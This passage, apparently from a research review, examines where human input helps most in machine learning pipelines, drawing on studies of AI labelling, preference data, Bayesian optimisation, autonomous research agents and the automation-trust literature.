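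Labelling everything with AI was cheaper and usually better. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 comments for $28, while 530 human labels cost $44. On three of the four classifiers, the AI labels gave F1 scores 0.048 to 0.068 higher than human labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, and on the fourth the results were similar. However, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on all the human labels. If people later review only the low-confidence predictions, they will see a smaller share of the mistakes.

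The wording of the question also mattered. When Hakimi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall judgement in a pilot, agreement was only slightly better than chance. They then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With the same split, the share of comments about welfare and economic competition that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile fell from 62% to 34%, within a point of the human rate. Rewriting a question once can therefore improve thousands of labels, which may be a better use of a person's time than answering a few hundred more questions.

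### Dividing comparisons between people and AI judges

Language models also learn from preference labels. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train the language model on many such comparisons, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. An AI judge can label comparisons far more cheaply, so developers have to decide which ones to send to a person.

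*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) compares whole mixtures of human and AI labels. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on each mixture, then uses those predictions to decide which comparisons go to people. The method's experiments tested reward models and their use in picking the best of several responses, but did not establish whether the benefit extends to training the language model itself.

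A second method, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find the AI judge's mistakes. The researchers first had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on its choices. For each comparison, they then subtracted the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o preferred. If the preferred response scores 3.1 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is +2.7. The choice fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices, so it is probably right. If the scores are 0.2 and 3.0, the difference is −2.8, and the label is reversed without human review. People label the comparisons just above the cut-off for automatic reversal, which might be −1.5.

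The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on only those AI labels that seem most reliable. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the full dataset.

On a dataset of 161,000 conversations, RLTHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the comparisons, which still left people about 9,700 to label. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. An AI judge then compared language models trained on the conversation labels with a common baseline. The model trained with RLTHF won 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one whose human labels covered a random 6% of the comparisons.

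Choosing good questions was not enough to achieve this. In a separate test with a weaker AI judge, accuracy on the conversations rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds of the full method. When the researchers stopped repeating the human labels and let the doubtful AI labels back in, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because thousands of uncorrected labels outweighed the few corrections. That was about the same accuracy as with no human labels.

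The human labels came from public datasets, and no live person answered any of these questions. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed those that conflicted with it, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did this because human mistakes were mixed in with the hard comparisons that RLTHF selects. Language models trained on the revised labels performed better, but the accuracy tests also used those labels as the correct answers. The simulated expert was therefore right by definition on the kind of question that real annotators had often answered wrongly.

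*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does more to catch confident errors. A language model solves each maths or physics problem eight times, and when enough of the answers agree, the method treats the most common one as correct. The problems with the least agreement go to an expert. The expert also receives some problems on which the answers agreed, chosen because they least resemble problems the expert has already confirmed the model got right. In the final round on a set of school maths problems, about 83% of the agreed answers chosen this way were wrong.

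After four rounds of 300 expert labels each, CoAct had raised a small Llama model's accuracy on the school problems from 23.5% to 43.6%. With the expert's labels alone, the model reached 36.4%. But on competition maths, where the model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems, CoAct did worse than random selection for the first two rounds, probably because the model's own answers were too unreliable to learn from.

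GPT-5 acted as the expert in these tests, with the correct answers for reference. Results were similar when it judged without them, and the researchers conclude that strong language models can replace human labellers. That may be true of school maths, in which case there is little reason to ask a person. The finding is much weaker evidence about questions of taste, where people can reasonably prefer different responses.

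Ding and colleagues consider such differences directly. An AI judge may predict some people's preferences well and others' badly, so their method estimates its error separately for each person and comparison. Let p be the judge's probability that a person prefers response A, and μ the average probability from three other models. The estimated squared error is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the judge's probability p and the other models' average μ are both 0.5, the estimate is 0.25. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.2, it is 0.65. Uncertainty sampling would select the first comparison before the second, but this rule selects the second first, so it can catch a confident error when the other models disagree with the judge. The method also gives extra weight to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly and to any group the developer wants to favour.

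With correct labels for 20% of the comparisons, the rule achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for uncertainty sampling with the same priorities. In one setting, however, doubling the weight of a group containing a tenth of the people directed over a third of the questions to that group and lowered the average quality of the labels. The people were personas with synthetic preferences, so the experiment shows how the rule distributes questions, but not whether real individuals would feel better represented.

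Other recent results conflict on whether choosing comparisons carefully is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random selection when training modern language models, and suggests that the models' existing knowledge makes elaborate selection redundant. However, it tested only one selection method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat other datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels, partly by choosing pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. Those savings are relative to fixed ways of building a dataset, so the two findings may be compatible.

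A developer may also care more about limiting errors than about improving average performance. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to divide items among sources such as a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. In the paper's tests, this cut labelling costs by about 79%, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

### An expert's guess in model search

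Model search can use a person's knowledge of which settings are likely to work. For the cancellation model, one setting is the maximum depth of a decision tree, which limits how many checks in a row can be applied to a customer's data. A company has to train and score a model to test each combination of settings, so it can't try them all.

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials by forecasting the score of every untried setting, along with a margin of uncertainty. It uses these forecasts to calculate each setting's acquisition value, a measure of how useful a trial would be. A common measure is the expected improvement over the best score so far, counting any worse result as zero improvement. The search tries the setting with the highest value, updates its forecasts and repeats.

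Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80.5%. The forecast is 81% for depth 6, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 79% for depth 12, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.70 points for depth 6 and 0.96 for depth 12. The search therefore tries depth 12, whose wider uncertainty makes a large gain more likely.

An analyst who has built similar models might think depth 6 is the better bet. πBO, a method that Hvarfner and colleagues published in 2022, adds such a guess by multiplying:

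acquisition value × π^(β/n)

Here π is the analyst's guess at the probability that a setting is the best, n is the trial number, and β expresses confidence in the guess. As n grows, the exponent β/n approaches zero. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the guess gradually stops affecting the choice.

Suppose the analyst gives depth 6 a probability of 0.8 and depth 12 a probability of 0.2, and β is 10. The acquisition values in the table stay fixed to isolate the effect of the guess.

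| Trial | Exponent | Value for depth 6 | Value for depth 12 | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0000001 | Depth 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 | Depth 6 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | Depth 12 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.81 | Depth 12 |

If the analyst is wrong, the search wastes some early trials and then recovers. With these figures, depth 12 overtakes depth 6 at trial 44. In a real search this would probably happen sooner, because disappointing results at depth 6 would lower that depth's acquisition value. A wrong guess wastes more trials when the analyst is more confident, and doubling β to 20 delays the change to trial 88. If the analyst gives a setting a probability of exactly zero, the search will never try it, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. An analyst should therefore give every plausible setting at least a small probability.

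If the company can afford only 20 trials, the wrong guess above could influence every choice. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers training the largest possible models cannot afford many runs. They benefit most from a good guess, but their short searches also leave the least time for the effect of a bad one to fade. PriorBand (Mallik and colleagues, 2023) uses an expert's guess in searches that save money by training candidates briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

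People may also learn something useful after the search has started. Lindauer and colleagues complain that many AutoML tools run once and return a single design, although users often discover constraints and preferences only when they discuss intermediate results with domain experts. The πBO formula would need to change to use such a late hint. At trial 100 the exponent is 0.1, so an analyst who considers one setting four times as likely as another would raise that setting's relative value by only 15%. Counting n from the moment of the hint would restore the hint's full influence, but a mistaken hint would then waste trials again. The engineers at Meta instead gave their agents such hints in plain language.

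Researchers can simulate an analyst by finding the best setting in advance and generating guesses at a chosen distance from it. This shows how much a guess of a given accuracy would help, but not how accurate real analysts' guesses are or whether analysts know when to be confident.

### How real people respond to questions

Simulated experts are likely to be most misleading on hard cases, which are the ones active learning tends to select. In the TikTok study, pairs of crowdworkers agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics, compared with over 90% on clear-cut ones. Yet only one worker labeled each training comment, and the simulation treated that label as correct. Practitioners in the survey by Romberg and colleagues named hard cases as the main obstacle when they used active learning.

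Simulating a perfect expert can greatly exaggerate the value of asking a person. Suppose that on the selected comparisons an AI judge is right 50% of the time and a person 70% of the time. Replacing 100 AI labels with human ones would add 20 correct labels on average, but would appear to add 50 in a simulation with a perfect expert.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a separate reliability and choose the annotator together with the question. Many of these models still treat an annotator's reliability as the same in every context. The rise in the radiologists' false alarms between early and late morning suggests that reliability can vary with context.

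People may also dislike being questioned. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a 2010 experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot concepts by showing it examples. Either the person chose the examples or the robot requested them. The robot learned faster when it made the requests, as a simulation would predict, but participants found the constant questions annoying and one-sided, and they lost some of their understanding of how the robot learned. Some reported that they would "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching". Guillory and Bilmes reported similar reactions to a film recommendation system in 2011.

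Under the cost rule for reviews, annoyance raises the cost of each question, and inattention makes the person less likely to notice a flaw later. The effect probably depends on the person's role. Amershi and colleagues note that active learning has worked well in text classification and object recognition, where developers often pay people to label over long periods. Someone teaching their own robot may expect more control. In the 2025 survey, practitioners on 28 of the 33 annotation projects said they would use active learning again, but the annotators may have felt differently.

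Real feedback can also be biased in ways that a simulation with accurate answers would miss. Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2008 that people who train software agents with rewards give far more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone confirmed this in 2012 and found that the imbalance could teach an agent to avoid its goal. In one of their tasks, users guided a simulated frog to water, and the task ended when the frog arrived. If users praised most of the frog's steps, wandering indefinitely would bring it more reward than reaching the water. Knox and Stone later designed an algorithm that could learn from such feedback.

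In other respects, simulating experts understates what people can contribute. In the 2008 experiment, users training an agent to bake a cake were supposed to reward only its past actions, but they also rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl. When the researchers changed the software to treat these rewards as guidance, the agent learned significantly better. In 2007, Stumpf and others asked people to correct an email classifier in any way they liked, and many suggested new features or changed the importance of existing ones. A simulation that accepts only labels cannot measure the value of such suggestions.

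People can also improve with practice. Students who used the program Wekinator to build gesture-controlled musical instruments learned to recognise noise in their training examples and provide clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to suit what the software could do. Stored answers don't change as training goes on, so simulations of long sessions may miss both the fatigue and the learning.

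## Experiments that compare intervention at different stages

Researchers can test where human input helps most by adding it at one stage of a pipeline, running the remaining stages as usual, and comparing the final results. So far they have mostly used crowd workers or scripted experts, whose input arrives on time and is usually right.

### Correcting one component at a time

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to photo-captioning software with three components. A detector lists words for the objects and activities in the photograph, a language model turns those words into 500 likely captions without seeing the photograph, and a reranker picks the caption that fits best.

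Crowd workers rated the software's captions for 1,000 photographs. Workers then corrected the output of one component. For one photograph, they removed "kite" from the detector's list and added "umbrella". The researchers ran the later components on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how a better component would affect the captions, before engineers spend months building one.

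| Component corrected | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.8% | $0 |
| Detector | Added and removed words | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | Removed clumsy or nonsensical captions | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | Chose the best of the top ten captions | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | All of the above | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Correcting the reranker achieved more than correcting the detector, which the software's designers had expected to be the best component to improve. It also cost less, at about $16 per percentage point of improvement, compared with $44 for the detector and $600 for the language model.

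Repairing one component may not help the whole system, because later components may be unable to use the improvement. When workers corrected only the detector's activity words, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%. The language model sometimes turned the correct words into nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and the new caption mentioned a person instead.

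Late corrections, by contrast, are limited by what earlier components produce. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's top ten, so choosing more carefully among them could not have helped. Correcting all three components raised the share of satisfactory captions by 29.1 points, slightly more than the 27.5-point sum of the gains from correcting each one separately. Similarly, in the cancellation pipeline, correcting the labels would do little for predictions about current customers if Churn Reason remained among the features.

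The reranker's position also gave it an advantage. Workers who corrected it were choosing the final caption, which other people then judged, whereas corrections to the detector could be lost in the two components that followed. Several trained workers decided each correction by majority vote, and a single analyst would probably make more mistakes. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect fixes by applying only some of the corrections.

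### Seven schedules of expert input

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared intervention schedules in a much longer pipeline. Their agents take a research idea through 23 stages, including a literature search, hypotheses, experiment design, coding, analysis and writing, and produce a finished paper. The researchers ran the pipeline on ten machine learning topics under seven schedules, 70 runs in all. A scripted expert supplied the input, which was the same at any stage that two schedules shared.

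The most successful schedule placed human input at six points. Three came before the experiment (literature screening, hypotheses and experiment design) and three came after it (analysis of results, the draft and a final quality check). Two other schedules each used half of these points, one the early three and the other the late three.

Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. The mean score and acceptance rate cover only valid papers (those from runs that did not fail). The last column, calculated here from the published figures, counts each failed run as zero.

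| Schedule | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted | Mean with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25% | 3.22 |
| Three checkpoints | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5.03 |
| Six chosen points | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 5.82 |
| Phase boundaries | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3.40 |
| Every stage | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5.19 |
| Early points only | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3.42 |
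| Late points only | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50% | 3.05 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input at a few important decisions works better than either full automation or approval at every stage. They say approval at every stage did worse than targeted input because most of the extra approvals added noise but no information.

### What early and late input repaired

Early input mainly made experiments feasible. For a topic on ensemble methods, which combine several models, the agents had planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions. The scripted expert cut these to 60, which the pipeline could finish, and specified suitable statistical tests. But a well-designed experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much, and early input alone raised the mean score by only 0.25.

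Late input mainly corrected the claims by limiting them to what the experiment had measured, but it could not supply missing measurements. Of the 13 failed runs across all schedules, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the software does not write a paper without usable results. Some of those runs lacked a software package or could not load a dataset, and a comment on the draft would come too late to fix either problem.

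One of the ten topics shows both kinds of repair. It concerns cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly training it on most of the data and testing it on the rest. *ARC Bench* (2026), the published set of topics, includes the task of comparing ways to divide small datasets to find which gives the lowest estimation bias, the gap between the estimated accuracy and the true one.

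With no human input, the agents compared eight strategies and reported zero bias and zero variance for all of them. Lower bias is better, so every strategy appeared perfect. The zeros passed the pipeline's check for invented numbers because the experiment had produced them. The agents then wrote a complete paper, even though the results could not answer its research question. This is a silent error, much like the near-perfect score of the cancellation model with data leakage.

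Under the six-point schedule, the scripted expert told the agents to verify that the strategies gave different results, to make sure the slowest strategy could finish within the time limit, and to avoid claims about anything missing from the logs. The new experiment found measurable differences among nine procedures. The paper stated its limitations and scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the unassisted paper.

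A person may not have been necessary to catch this error. In the unassisted run, an automatic check flagged the identical results, but the pipeline continued anyway. A rule that stopped the run on that warning might have been enough. In the assisted run, debating agents also questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences, so the scripted expert may not have been the only reason that run avoided the error. The expert's instruction also described exactly the fault that ruined the unassisted run, which a live researcher would have had to think of.

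### How far the results support six chosen points

Intervening at six chosen points scored higher than requiring approval at every stage, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how failures count. The lead is 2.08 points among valid papers and about 0.63 if each failed run scores zero. The larger lead does not seem to come from easier topics, since Liu and colleagues found a lead of 2.16 when they compared the two schedules on matched topics. The 2.08 figure should matter more to someone who wants the best possible paper and can accept a failed run, and the 0.63 figure to someone who needs a result from every run. Scoring failed runs as zero may be too harsh, because a run that stops for lack of evidence does less damage than a misleading paper.

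The researchers tested each schedule on only ten topics. Intervening at six chosen points produced seven accepted papers, approval at every stage produced five, and no input produced two. If the first two schedules were equally good and 12 of their 20 runs ended in acceptance, the six-point schedule would get at least seven of the 12 by chance about a third of the time. The evidence that six chosen points are better than no input is stronger, because a gap at least that large in favour of the six-point schedule would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. These calculations treat the runs as independent and don't account for the six-point schedule standing out only after the researchers had tried several.

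The results of the late-only schedule also suggest how much luck was involved. It produced six valid papers, two fewer than the schedule with no input, although its first input came at stage 14, after the experiments had finished. Random variation is the more likely explanation, though late input could conceivably make a run fail. Liu and colleagues ran each topic only once under each schedule, and they warn that one unlucky turn can determine the outcome of a run.

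Luck could also explain the odd result for approval at every stage. This schedule included the same expert input at the six chosen points, plus other interventions that were mostly simple approvals. Approving a step that would have gone ahead anyway seems unlikely to lower a paper's score by two points. With live people, extra approvals could well do harm by tiring them or teaching them to click without reading. This is the usual objection to frequent checkpoints, but the experiment provides little evidence about it because a script gave the approvals.

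The number of interventions is also unclear. The table in *AutoResearchClaw* lists 6 for the six-point schedule and 23 for every stage, but the text gives 19 and 29. The six-point schedule allowed extra pauses when the system was uncertain, which might account for some of the difference. Six chosen points need about a quarter as many interventions as approval at every stage by the table's figures, but about two-thirds as many by the text's.

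The scoring is another weakness. In the cross-validation case, both scores came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20. The averages in the table probably did too, since they use the same scale. Some schedules also added expert input at stage 20. The four that definitely did all averaged above 5, and the other three averaged below 5. These results can't show whether late input improved the papers or influenced the check that scored them.

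A separate test with reviewers outside the pipeline found a much smaller benefit. Two AI reviewers read the code, logs and conclusions from experiments on 25 topics and scored them from 0 to 1. The six-point schedule averaged 0.648 and no input averaged 0.596, an improvement of 9%. In the main experiment, these two schedules produced eight valid papers each, and the papers' mean quality was 80% higher with the six-point schedule than with no input. The two tests measure different things, because the outside reviewers did not judge the finished papers, so better writing could not raise their scores. Most of the 9% came from better analysis of results, and scores for writing and running the code barely changed.

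Repeating a run may sometimes be a cheap alternative to expert input. Liu and colleagues ran each of the ten topics three times without input and kept the best-scoring paper, which raised the mean score to 5.62, higher than with approval at every stage. However, only three of the ten papers were accepted, and keeping the highest of three scores raises the mean partly because some scores are high by chance. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model fees, so two extra runs may cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

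### Specific advice and stalled runs

The content of a person's feedback may matter more than the stage at which they give it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested this on agents that design benchmarks, which are sets of problems for testing AI models. The benchmarks were meant to be hard for current models, so lower scores were better. Without human feedback, three models scored 90, 84 and 80 on the agents' benchmark. General feedback on the proposal barely changed the scores, which were 84.4, 83.7 and 81. Detailed feedback at the same stage lowered them to 43.5, 51.2 and 39.1.

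The comparison without feedback rests on a single run, and a harder benchmark is useful only if its problems are still fair. But general and detailed feedback given at the same stage produced very different results. Liu and colleagues could not have found an effect of detail, because they kept the input at each stage the same. Their weak result for early input may therefore be due as much to the script as to the timing.

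Specific advice also helped after a run had stalled. *Aligning Autoresearch* continued a stalled run from its sixth iteration with three new instructions. The agents were to set a task lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by whether the original bug was gone. These instructions told the agents how to build the benchmark without changing what it was meant to measure.

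*PaperClaw* (2026) suggests that steering helps most when a run has stalled. In its test of another paper-writing system, a completed run without human input and a run with continuous human feedback both scored 7.0. A separate run without input stopped at a feasibility check and scored 3.0. The first two runs covered different topics, so their equal scores could hide a real benefit from feedback, and the advantage for stalled runs is inferred from the low score of one unfinished paper. If that advantage is real, a company could save expert time by asking for help only when a run has produced no usable results. This approach would not catch the cross-validation error, because the run with that error finished.

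### Data checks that agents ignore

In the cancellation pipeline, a person who knows the records might find the leak by inspecting the data before the search begins. In this step, called exploratory data analysis, data scientists look at how values are distributed, which entries are missing and which columns are correlated, then use what they find to choose features and models. The step helps in an automated pipeline only if the agents that build the model act on the findings.

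In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents rely on data analysis. They studied two agent systems, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine tabular prediction tasks. Both systems write a program, run it, and improve or debug it according to its score. The researchers gave the agents a deliberately misleading data analysis. If the agents relied on it, they should choose worse features and their scores should fall.

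The scores did not change consistently, and the differences were not statistically significant. According to a language model's review of the agents' work, AIDE acknowledged the misleading analysis in only 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of features in 5%. In ordinary runs without the inserted analysis, the agents never explored the data on their own, partly because their standing instructions were to skip exploratory analysis when drafting, improving and debugging programs.

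In most cases the agents did not mention the poor analysis at all, which looks more like neglect than a sound decision to examine and reject it. Au and colleagues did not report what happens when the analysis is correct. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because a leading one would have cost about ten times as much per token. More capable models may take more notice of the analysis.

The same agents did respond to other kinds of text. When Au and colleagues added a shared list of programming calls that had crashed and the replacements that worked, AIDE's results reached the top 10% of human competitors in 38 of 90 runs, up from 22. Instructions on how to tune a model's settings improved AIDE's average scores on seven of the nine tasks. Both additions specified what to do, whereas the data analysis gave findings whose implications the agent had to work out. A direct instruction also stopped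 some agents from using leaking columns in the hospital data.

Findings can still help if designers build the next stage around them. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for economic research in which software lists the available variables and summarises the data before a language model proposes questions. Two researchers judged 69 of its 79 questions (87%) feasible with the data. When the same model received only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, 34 of 82 questions (41%) were feasible. The comparison favours the first setup, because a model that has not seen the list of variables will often propose questions that need variables the dataset lacks, which was the most common fault. It also measures whether a question can be answered, which is a much lower standard than whether the data are free of leaks.

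A person who checks the data for an agent should therefore do more than leave a comment. An analyst may correctly note that "Churn Reason is recorded only after customers leave", but the agent may keep the column anyway. It would be safer to delete the column from the table the agent receives and have software reject any program that restores it. If deletion can't solve the problem, as with a satisfaction score of uncertain date, the analyst can give a direct instruction and then read the finished program to check that the agent followed it.

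## Laboratory experiments on trust, reliance and attention

A checkpoint helps only if the person is paying attention and knows the work well enough to recognise a fault. Experiments with scripted experts can't test either condition. For decades, researchers have studied how real people work with automation, mostly on tasks such as navigation, process control and image classification. These tasks differ from building a model, but they also require a person to work with a system that is usually right and to notice when it is wrong.

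### The ironies of automation

Much of this research goes back to an argument Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants and aircraft. It starts from the premise that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest. The remaining tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

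Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. A once-experienced operator who now only watches may perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They develop that knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens.

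A takeover usually happens because the process is behaving abnormally, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation, as well as an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that picture.

Bainbridge also points out that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no reliable way to check each decision and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

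Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training. The people who first supervised automated plants had learned to do the job by hand, but later generations would not have those skills.

Parts of this argument apply well to machine learning pipelines. An analyst who has built cancellation models by hand would probably distrust the Churn Reason column, while one who has only approved finished models may never have seen data leakage. The problem of people having to take over suddenly matters less, since a company can usually pause a model search while someone investigates. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, which is true of most model searches but not of an aircraft in flight.

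### Taking over after passive monitoring

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules taken from specialists, and then made the system fail. Participants with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening in the task, took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The slower decisions probably reflect lost awareness rather than lost skill, since skills take longer than a single experiment to fade.

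An intermediate level of automation might be the best choice if keeping some control preserves awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such levels in a task where conditions kept changing. The results did not fit this reasoning neatly, because both awareness and workload tended to rise with more automation.

In 2014, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as deciding as well as analysing. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. On this measure, +1 means a result always rose with automation and −1 means it always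 fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved performance when the system worked normally and worsened it after the automation failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to the way taller trees fall harder.

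The trade-off looked steepest where the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This may be because people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the task. In the cancellation system, this would favour giving the manager a list of customers ranked by risk and letting the manager decide who gets an offer. But the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure how people performed by hand after a breakdown. In addition, most participants across all 18 experiments were students.

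Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern in licensed professional crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and more automation did not make them worse at handling failures.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, software that guided crews through test procedures, kept working throughout. They also object that the awareness measure asked which readings were important but not what they currently were, that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did show the expected loss of involvement. They consider it an open question whether the trade-off occurs in complex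 workplaces.

Both kinds of failure occur in machine learning pipelines. When the search for a cancellation model picks the leaking column, the automation has gone wrong, as in the experiments behind the meta-analysis. A competitor's move into San Diego is closer to the stuck valve, because the software still works as designed but conditions have changed. A high degree of automation might therefore make people worse at catching the leak but not at responding to the competitor.

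### Why a person and an AI together can lose to the AI alone

These experiments compare people who have more automation with people who have less. A company choosing where to put a checkpoint also needs to know whether adding a person gives better results than the software alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, which allowed 370 comparisons.

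The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can combine tasks with different scoring. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually helped the people, but on average, using only the stronger of the two would have produced better results.

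Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments by Cabrera and others in which participants classified images of birds or judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. On birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was higher than either achieved alone.

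The table reconstructs what might happen in 100 cases of each task, assuming that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the person keeps any answer they both agree on.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 59 |
| Only the AI right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Disagreements the person settles correctly | 29 of 48 | 31 of 36 |
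| Right together | 69 | 90 |

On hotel reviews, the person settles 60% of the disagreements correctly, while always siding with the AI would settle 33 of the 48 correctly, or 69%. On birds, the person settles 86% correctly, far better than always following either one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their wider results fit this, since combinations of people and AI beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger alone and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

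Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into formal conditions. If people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree, the combination of the two does better than the AI alone only when the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than they overturn right ones. It does better than the person alone only when the AI's advice fixes more mistakes than it introduces. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI discouraged people from correcting it. Combinations could still succeed when people were biased towards accepting the AI's advice, if people and the AI tended to make different errors.

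People and software are most likely to make different errors when they have different information. An analyst may predict cancellations less accurately than the software but still know that staff fill in Churn Reason after a customer leaves. A checkpoint where the analyst reviews the origin of each column uses that knowledge. A checkpoint where the analyst second-guesses predictions for individual customers would be more like the task with the hotel reviews.

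The type of task also mattered. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that AI can fill in around a person's idea. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

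That set-up resembles an approval step, in which an agent proposes a finished model and a person accepts or rejects it. Specifying the goal is more like creation, because the person contributes something and the software does the rest. This analogy would favour having people specify the goal over having them approve the model, but the meta-analysis did not test pipelines. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps.

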